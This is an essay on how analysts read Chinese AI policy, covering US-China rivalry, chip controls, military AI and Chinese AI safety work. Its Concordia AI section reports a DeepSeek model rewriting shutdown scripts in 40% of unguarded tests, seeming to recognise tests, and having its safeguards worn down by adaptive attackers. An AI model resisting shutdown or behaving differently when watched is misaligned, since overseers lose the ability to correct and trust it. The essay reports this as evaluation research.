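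Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS is wary of assigning one motive to Beijing. She pointed out in DigiChina's July forum that "controllable" (可控), a common term in Chinese AI policy, can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She was equally careful about reports that China might restrict foreign access to its best models. The reason could be safety, or Beijing might want to stop its know-how from leaking abroad.

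Trivium China has a 40-person team and sells policy tracking, reports and briefings. Kendra Schaefer, who leads its technology research, has been in China since 2002 and briefs investors, companies and governments, according to the Hinrich Foundation. Trivium's analysts go through hundreds of Chinese-language documents every weekday, according to its *Our process*. They also follow what influential advisers say in public, which is roughly the third layer of Sheehan's funnel, so that clients can see what leaders are hearing before a decision.

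Schaefer sees more strategy in China's AI policy than Arcesati does. In Trivium China's *Regulating open source* (2026), she reads Xi's speech at the World AI Conference as putting stability ahead of near-term gains, and calls AI a "decade-long play". In her account, China wants to supply the AI that the developing world runs on, have a large say in the global rules, and make the best use of the technology in its industries. It would then make sense for Beijing to slow some model releases and take a hard line on imports of Nvidia's chips, both of which would be odd if China were racing to build the best model.

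Jordan Schneider, who founded ChinaTalk, doubts Schaefer's view that popular open-weight models give Beijing a rare chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. In a July 2026 CFR podcast, *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute*, Schneider said that Chinese companies first gave their models away because nobody would have tried them otherwise, and that Xi embraced the practice later. He also thought that a free download creates little dependence, because users can switch models far more easily than a country can replace a Huawei phone network. His history seems right, though a policy that begins by accident can still become deliberate. His argument about dependence is stronger than Schaefer's, at least while China has few chips to spare for running its models abroad.

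Sheehan says China's leaders care about AI mainly for what it can do for other industries. In *How China Thinks About AI*, an interview with Thompson (2026), he contrasted China's "AI+" plan, which adds AI to manufacturing, science and many other fields, with the debate in America, where people judge every development by how close it brings artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine as capable as human experts in every field. Triolo and Samm Sacks came away from the conference with a similar impression, finding it more like a tour of the whole economy than an AI event (Sinica Podcast, 2026). Martin Chorzempa, an economist in Washington, told Thompson that Chinese companies take AGI more seriously than most people believe, and pointed out that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI both name it as their goal. Chorzempa and Sheehan can both be right, since Chorzempa is describing companies and Sheehan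 the political leadership.

The leaders' aims are also changing. Sheehan reports in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that fear of mass unemployment has risen sharply over two years and has apparently reached senior officials, who now worry about both job losses and public anxiety about them. An explanation of Chinese policy based only on rivalry with the United States would leave out these domestic concerns.

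### Ding and the slow spread of technology

Jeffrey Ding of ChinAI thinks analysts pay too much attention to who invents a technology. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity shift the balance of power only as they spread through a whole economy, which takes decades, and that the countries that spread them best come out ahead. Ding believes China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning it is much better at producing advanced technology than at getting ordinary businesses to use it. For example, Alibaba runs one of the world's big cloud services, but Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate.

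This puts Ding at odds with Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. Its paper "2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership", published on 14 May 2026, described one scenario in which the United States has a commanding lead and another in which China stays level and authoritarian governments set the rules. Anthropic called for stronger efforts to keep export-controlled chips from Chinese labs. Ding, a churchgoer and former evangelical, responded about two weeks later in ChinAI with *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, which compared the paper to religious dogma and disputed seven of its assumptions.

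Three of Ding's disagreements with Anthropic matter most. Anthropic expected the next two years to be decisive, but Ding had been hearing since 2017 that AGI was two years away. Anthropic wrote that a military could field a new AI capability in weeks. Ding replied that electricity took decades to change armies, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He also cited an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built software without writing any code by hand, and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's bad output. A whole army or economy would need far longer to adjust. Anthropic also assumed that if China's models matched America's, China would be better at putting them to use, but Ding thinks China's diffusion deficit makes the opposite more likely.

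One reader who had learned a lot from Ding's book objected in the comments that Ding wasn't taking seriously the chance that AI could improve massively in a short time. The reader wrote that, apart from one sentence, Ding dismissed recursive self-improvement, the process behind an "intelligence explosion".

The reader is right that "always two years away" is a poor argument after the progress of 2026, and by December Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* had placed self-improvement at the centre of the American debate on technology controls. But Ding's main claim doesn't depend on AGI being far off. A factory has to reorganise around a new tool however clever the tool is, unless AI becomes able to do most of the reorganising too. Hacking is a harder case for him, because a model that finds security flaws is useful as soon as it is finished. Ding answers that defenders get the same help,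 but that is true only of defenders with access to the model.

Sheehan told Thompson that the United States and China really are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither dares to slow down alone. But he questioned whether superintelligence would give China a "decisive strategic advantage" that would let it defeat America's cyber and nuclear forces all at once. He said nuclear security specialists find that very hard to accept.

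### Computing power and export controls

Schneider focuses on chips. On the CFR podcast, he said that the best Chinese models had gone from 18 months behind the American ones to perhaps six, with some fluctuation, but that this gap mattered less than how much AI each country could run. Companies can't copy a chip factory the way they can copy methods or even steal a finished model. He estimated that the rest of the world had 10 to 13 times China's computing power, and expected the ratio to hold for five years because the factories and their equipment can be counted in advance.

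The ratio is less certain than Schneider made it sound. ChinaTalk's own Irene Zhang wrote the same month that nobody has high-confidence estimates of China's computing power, because satellite pictures of a data centre don't show which chips are inside or how heavily they are used. An error of a few points wouldn't change Schneider's conclusion, but a large hidden stock of chips might.

Triolo accepts that the shortage is real but doubts that American export controls will work as intended. In a 2024 article for the journal *American Affairs*, he argued that Chinese chipmakers used to prefer foreign equipment, and that the controls gave them a strong reason to work with domestic suppliers instead. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), the editors similarly describe an AI industry "adapting around" its limits. Triolo spent more than 25 years in the US government,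 according to DigiChina, and is now a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce says he advises technology and financial companies on regulation in China and elsewhere. Some such companies would presumably gain from looser controls, which is a reason to check his argument but doesn't make it wrong.

Much of this disagreement is about how soon AI will matter, which neither side can settle by reading Chinese documents more closely. If AI will decide the balance of power within a few years, then a tenfold advantage in chips is worth protecting even if China eventually builds its own. Ding argues that if AI takes ten years or more to matter, chip controls bring less benefit and their side effects have time to grow.

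### A Chinese model as capable as Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos proved so good at finding security flaws that the company released it only to selected users, through a programme called Project Glasswing, and the Trump administration dropped its hands-off approach to AI. The co-founder of the Chinese lab Z.ai has predicted a Chinese equivalent by the end of 2026. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, published in July 2026, uses a fictional Z.ai model to explore how Beijing would respond to one.

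In the first scenario, Z.ai publishes the model for anyone to download. Companies and hackers around the world adopt it, and Beijing tolerates the damage but licenses later models more strictly. In the second, ministries and big state companies get the model first and use it to repair their own systems, while the security services look for weaknesses abroad. Trusted private companies get it next, and the public waits months for a weakened version, partly because no official wants the blame for approving it. In the third, the state keeps the full model for itself and uses it to hack less prepared countries.

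Four members of the team gave their odds:

| | Open release | Staged access | State keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan Schneider | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene Zhang | 30% | 25% | 45% |

Schneider reasoned that the benefits of an open release are spread thinly, while the harm falls on a security establishment that doesn't want to share hacking tools. Aqib gave open release more weight because Moonshot had just launched its powerful Kimi K3 model with no visible scrutiny. Lily worried that everyone expert enough to brief the government also has a stake in the industry. Zhang pointed to China's history of secret weapons programmes and added that outsiders wouldn't find out if she was right, which makes her forecast the hardest to test.

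Despite their differences, all four thought some kind of restriction was more likely than not. Fedasiuk (2026) likewise wrote in October, in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain free to download. Singer and Sheehan's cycle also suggests that restrictions will follow as Chinese models get stronger. These forecasts conflict with Xi's July speech in favour of openness, but Schneider noted that Xi also called for AI to be safe and controllable in that speech, which leaves Beijing room to change course.

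### Kania on military AI

Elsa Kania studied the writings of officers and strategists in the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Her 2017 report *Battlefield Singularity*, published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, introduced many English readers to their idea of "intelligentized" (智能化) warfare. The PLA had been preparing for "informatized" war, which depends on networks and precision weapons. In the next stage, intelligentized war, its writers expected AI to be used in everything from intelligence analysis to command. Some foresaw a battlefield "singularity," when combat would become too fast for humans to follow. Kania thought that the PLA hoped to use AI to leap ahead of the United States, and that it might draw on private companies through military-civil fusion.

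Later evidence supports Kania's view of the direction the PLA was taking. China's 2019 defence white paper said intelligent warfare was on the horizon. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy, examined nearly 350 Chinese military contracts for AI equipment from 2020, which show that the PLA was buying the technology as well as theorising about it.

A Chinese leap ahead in military AI is much more doubtful. Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles for a 2024 CSET study and found defence experts worried about technical obstacles to using AI in war. In a forthcoming paper, Ding finds that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and people between military and civilian industry. Military theorists everywhere write about the wars they would like to be ready for, so their articles are better evidence of a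 military's ambitions than of its abilities.

Kania also described China's position on autonomous weapons as strategic ambiguity. In April 2018, Chinese diplomats at the United Nations in Geneva said they wanted a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons, which some news outlets called a major concession in their headlines. The ban would cover only the use of such weapons, so countries could go on developing them. China also defined them so narrowly that hardly any real weapon would qualify. Among other things, the weapon had to be impossible to switch off and able to learn by itself in ways that exceeded human expectations.

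This reading has held up well. In a 2022 working paper, China divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones, and defined the unacceptable ones by much the same list of features. In November 2024, Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, but that agreement does not cover conventional weapons.

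## Does China take AI safety seriously, and why do interpreters disagree?

"China" can mean Xi and other leaders, the officials who write and enforce the rules, or the laboratories that train the models. Interpreters who answer yes mostly cite what leaders have been saying since the summer of 2026, while those who doubt it mostly cite what the rules require and how the laboratories behave. Both groups can be right, and much of their disagreement comes from how they weigh this evidence. They also disagree about whether the leaders' words will change anything.

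### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi opened the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026. The headline of a live report in Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post*, *Xi Jinping calls for 'openness', opposes 'one country' rule in AI* (2026), didn't mention safety. People who work on AI safety quickly focused on a passage in which Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI's risks, and said that AI must always remain under human control. Jordan Schneider read the passage out on the ChinaTalk podcast episode *Kimi and Xi* and called it perhaps the most interesting in the speech.

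Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, writing in DigiChina's forum on the conference, noticed that Xi had used the term "loss of control" (失控). It was his first known mention of the idea as a risk of AI in particular. He had raised it at a Politburo study session in January, but he was speaking then about future technologies in general.

Arcesati still doubted that Xi was worried about alignment, the problem of models' aims drifting from people's. Xi's distinction between 内生 and 衍生 risks, which DigiChina translates as "inherent and secondary", is the best hint that he might be worried, since inherent risks could include flaws in the model itself. But Arcesati also cited an essay, published a day earlier in the Party's main theory journal, that seemed to count people keeping their own judgement and power as part of human control. An AI that did exactly as it was told could still threaten that kind of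 control if people came to rely on it for their thinking.

Other interpreters translate the two terms differently. ChinaTalk uses "endogenous and derivative". Kristy Loke, a research fellow who contributed to the Asia Society collection by Graylin and colleagues, uses "internal" and "external", and sees an overlap with Western concerns about misalignment and misuse. "External" is a rather loose translation, since 衍生 describes something that grows out of something else, and it makes Xi sound closer to the Western debate than he does in Chinese.

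Xiaomeng Lu, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, noted that Xi gave safety a prominent place in his remarks, whereas Chinese leaders used to leave it to the end or mention it briefly in a list. Xi had also discussed it at some length at a science conference a few days before. Lu argued that safety seemed a distant problem while Chinese models lagged. Now that they are close to the frontier, in Lu's view, China has to show that it shares other countries' concerns if it wants to lead. Lu left open whether the shift was strategic or opportunistic, and whether any action would follow.

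Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expected action fairly soon, including more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies can publish, although she thought Xi was still putting development and stability first. Her reading is useful because later events can prove it wrong. The results so far are mixed. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported in December that officials had announced plans for legislation covering AI's whole life cycle, and that version 3.0 of the national AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September, explicitly added loss of control. Neither measure yet forces a company to hold back a model.

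The ChinaTalk team thought Xi's speech treated AI as a normal technology. Aqib Zakaria said that Americans see a contradiction in Xi wanting AI to be both open and safe, whereas Chinese officials compare it to the internet, which they wanted everywhere, with good cybersecurity. Irene Zhang thought Xi was setting out an ideological line, and doubted that he was giving the CAC instructions. Schneider compared the speech to Xi's friendly address at Davos in 2017, which China followed within weeks with economic pressure on South Korea. But he thought the government would change course quickly if a model frightened officials.

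Concordia AI treated the speech as more important for safety. It put Xi in the title of its special edition on "key AI safety updates" from the conference. Its founder and chief executive, Brian Tse, told Sixth Tone, a Shanghai-based news site, that there was now more discussion of cybersecurity in China. Paul Triolo, also writing for the Asia Society, called Xi's reference to safety groundbreaking. He reported that a leading safety researcher had joked that the remarks "could have been written by me".

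Anyone can check these readings against the speech, and they are mostly compatible. Xi said more about safety than before, and he probably meant several things by it. The speech doesn't show how much regulators or engineers will do differently.

### What the rules require

China already requires companies to test some AI products before release, a point that came up when Tse discussed the country's approach on *Chinese AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. But passing a test for banned political content is little evidence that a model couldn't help someone build a weapon. Loke, who is fairly positive about Chinese regulation, describes the 2023 rules on generative AI as focused on prohibited, harmful or politically sensitive material. Lu finds that the state still places few requirements on the general-purpose models underneath the products.

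Zakaria doesn't think regulators check models for skill at hacking or biology. Zhang agreed that this was true on paper, but said the CAC is probably in close contact with the labs and likely knows what a model can do before it is released. That is plausible, but readers can't check it.

The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, objects that "safety" in official Chinese usage includes political control. English readers can easily miss this because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC 2026) similarly finds that developers increasingly have to build political requirements into AI systems themselves. Contacts close to the regulators told Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society that "safety" in practice means security and control of information.

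This objection seems right about the rules now in force, and it's a good reason not to count up every Chinese document with "safety" in the title. But it doesn't show that the concern about dangerous models is fake. The same officials can want both, and some institutions work on both. Zhou Bowen, for instance, chairs TC260's working group on AI safety and runs Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory that builds and tests frontier models. One of the working group's vice-chairs comes from a research institute of the police ministry. According to AI Safety in China, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks at the group's first meeting, in March 2026. The group's priorities for the year included the safety of AI agents and the "anthropomorphic" services covered by the companion-chatbot rules.

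CAICT has acknowledged that AGI might escape human control but has not done much about it yet. Its November 2025 report ranked this risk as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term, AI Safety in China reported. CAICT took misuse more seriously, and its tests of coding models found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The ranking of AGI risk depends on timing and predates both Mythos and Xi's speech, so it may already be out of date.

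CAICT continued its testing in 2026, inviting companies to register for June and July tests in five categories and offering certificates, according to Jeffrey Ding's summary of the announcement in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Registration is voluntary, so a company that expects to do badly can stay away, and readers would learn little from a list of certified models about the models that never registered.

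Beijing's confidence in its own power may also explain why loss of control hasn't ranked higher. In *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026), Lily Kuo suggested that officials could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining whoever was responsible. That might work for a model running in a Chinese data centre, but it wouldn't help with an open-weight model that people abroad had already downloaded. Thorbecke draws the opposite conclusion from the same trait, arguing that a party obsessed with control has little reason to let AI operate unchecked.

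### What laboratories do

Graylin gives the bleakest account of the laboratories. After visiting the Shanghai conference, he wrote that they generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority, and that loss of control was "largely absent" from their concerns. This is one contributor's report of conversations with people he doesn't name, not a finding by the Asia Society, which published it alongside Triolo's much more hopeful account. Some of those people also told Graylin that American chip controls make AI less safe, because a laboratory short of computing power tests less thoroughly. That is probably partly true, but a company that wants more chips would also have reason to say it.

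Lily Ottinger of ChinaTalk also got the impression from talks with Chinese researchers that they expected to make their models exactly as safe as the law requires and then stop thinking about safety. Two people heard this separately, which makes it somewhat more credible, though both relied on private conversations.

A third estimate comes from CMLKevin and Sarah Sun, who run an AI safety community in China whose students often work at the laboratories. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) puts the number of staff working on alignment and reducing harm at only five to ten in each of the main companies. They didn't explain how they arrived at the figure, and they were looking for partners and donations to help fill the gap.

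The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only 31 of them, or 3.6%, had a result for that specific model, and only nine had one by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813. The companies may have run tests and kept the results private. The 857 releases must also include many minor versions that few companies anywhere would write a safety report about, so the percentage probably understates how often the companies publish results for their flagship models. Even so, nine models with results by launch is very few for a period of more than five years.

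Promises have been a poor guide to this behaviour. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments similar to those that developers elsewhere had made at a summit in Seoul. DeepSeek signed, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* pointed out that it was missing from a second round the following year. Yet by November 2026 DeepSeek had paid an outside organisation to test whether its model could escape human control.

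Other companies changed their behaviour at about the same time. Thorbecke reports that Tencent became the first major Chinese AI company to publish independent tests of frontier risks, in an 81-page document on its Hy4 model. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai released GLM 5.3 in stages after security reviews, and Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship closed. Alibaba may simply want to charge for it, but it is harder to find a commercial reason for Moonshot to weaken its model on purpose. All of this happened after Graylin's and Ottinger's conversations, and most of it after the SemiAnalysis count ended. It's a few months of evidence against several years, so it's too early to call the older picture wrong.

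### Concordia AI's case

Concordia AI has done more than anyone to collect evidence that Chinese work on safety is real and growing. It published the 2026 edition of its *State of AI Safety in China* report in July. Its best-known figure is the number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety, which rose from around 36 in June 2025 to 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Two years earlier, Concordia had found nearly 15 a month in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). The number of key research groups it identified rose from 11 to 28 over the same period.

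The growth is large enough that a few disputed papers wouldn't change it. But 20 of the 28 groups are at universities, and Shanghai AI Lab co-wrote about a tenth of the papers. A professor can publish a good method for detecting deception in a model without any company using it. The count doesn't measure quality, money or jobs either. Nick Corvino wrote in ChinaTalk in October that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". The count also doesn't show what share of AI papers is about safety, which matters because the number of AI papers of every kind has been rising.

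Concordia's risk monitor is better evidence about the models themselves. It scores leading Chinese and foreign models for their risk of misuse in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and for loss of control, using standard benchmarks and attempts to break the models' safeguards. The results have often been unflattering. In an early summary, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, Concordia reported that the highest risk score for loss of control had risen 50% in a year. The American GPT and Claude models had stayed at low risk, while risk scores for DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen had risen sharply before improving in some areas.

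The 2026 updates were no less critical. In May, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety on loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia had launched a second version of the monitor in July, so the August scores may not be directly comparable with earlier ones, depending on how much the method changed.

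These findings matter because Concordia has ties to organizations it studies. It advises companies, and it wrote a framework for managing frontier risks with Shanghai AI Lab, whose papers it counts. DeepSeek paid for the evaluation that Concordia published in November. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that the fee was fixed in advance and that DeepSeek couldn't revise or veto the findings.

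Overall, the evaluators found DeepSeek's model less dangerous than the best open and closed models, and much safer than its predecessor. But without added guardrails, it rewrote the scripts meant to shut it down in 40% of the relevant cases, compared with 12% with guardrails. The 40% figure is more worrying for an open-weight model, since anyone who downloads it can leave the guardrails off. Attackers who kept adapting their prompts also lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100.

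The evaluators added that the model often seemed to recognise the shutdown tests as tests, so it may behave differently in real use. They also tested it only through DeepSeek's online interface and did not examine its internal workings. Still, the report would hardly have pleased a company that wanted its model declared safe, and other researchers can try to repeat the tests.

Concordia also explains China to people abroad. Its staff visited OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in October 2026 to brief employees, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026). An organisation that depends on cooperation has some reason to see willing partners. I expect this to affect which developments Concordia headlines more than the test scores it reports, and readers can allow for it.

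Triolo's account of the institutions supports Concordia's. He argues that foreigners spent too long asking where China's AI safety institute was, when Beijing was building a network of laboratories, universities and standards bodies that divide the work. Shanghai AI Lab is perhaps the most capable evaluator in the network. But Triolo found little public evidence that it can legally demand access to a company's model before release, or that a bad test result would stop the release.

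### The Chinese reaction to a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for slowing the development of the most powerful AI. China's foreign ministry called it "fearmongering", and the *Global Times*, a nationalist state newspaper, called it a "Cold War script". Many people took these responses to mean that China had rejected the idea.

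Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of Carnegie disagreed. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (2026), they argue that most of the Chinese technology and policy community was sceptical, which is different from rejecting a slowdown outright. Sceptics may doubt Amodei's motives or think the plan unworkable, and a better plan or a more trusted messenger could persuade them.

The essay gives them a good argument. Amodei wanted America to keep its lead while it slowed down, by tightening chip controls on China and stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the output of American ones. The official attacks were overwhelmingly about these measures and hardly mentioned the slowdown. Earlier in the summer, OpenAI's chief executive, Anthropic executives and more than a thousand employees of AI companies had said that development might need to slow. Chinese media covered those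 statements, but the government didn't respond. The statements were less prominent than Amodei's essay, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the anger was about containment.

One Chinese engineer's response to Amodei's essay illustrates scepticism about motives. The day after the essay appeared, Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, wrote a blog post that went viral. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) translates part of it. Liu expected AI to match his own specialist work within a year and felt he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He was plainly unhappy about the race, but he trusted neither Anthropic nor OpenAI with the most advanced AI. He wanted everyone to have it cheaply and openly, which is close to the opposite of what Amodei proposed.

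The most hopeful part of Zhuang and Sheehan's evidence is that influential people in Chinese AI policy had told them privately of growing concern about frontier risks and an interest in slowing down. Readers can't check this, though they can look up the ministry's statement, the editorials and Liu's post. Sheehan has followed these circles for years, and his account is probably accurate. But people who talk to a Washington think tank may be more open to cooperation than their colleagues, and they may not win the argument despite their influence.

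Sheehan's view of China's leaders has become more definite since 2024, as his reaction to the *Qiushi* article showed. Because the United States and China are still rivals, he proposes what he calls "AI safety in parallel," in which each country makes its own AI safer without waiting for a grand agreement with the other. DeepSeek hired an evaluator and Moonshot weakened its model's hacking skills, both without a treaty.

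A slowdown is much harder to do in parallel, because whoever slows down first may fall behind. So far, the US and China have agreed only to easier measures. Lee (2026) notes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that when Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but not to slow down. After Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. The one-line Chinese account of their AI discussion repeated that AI should always be under human control.
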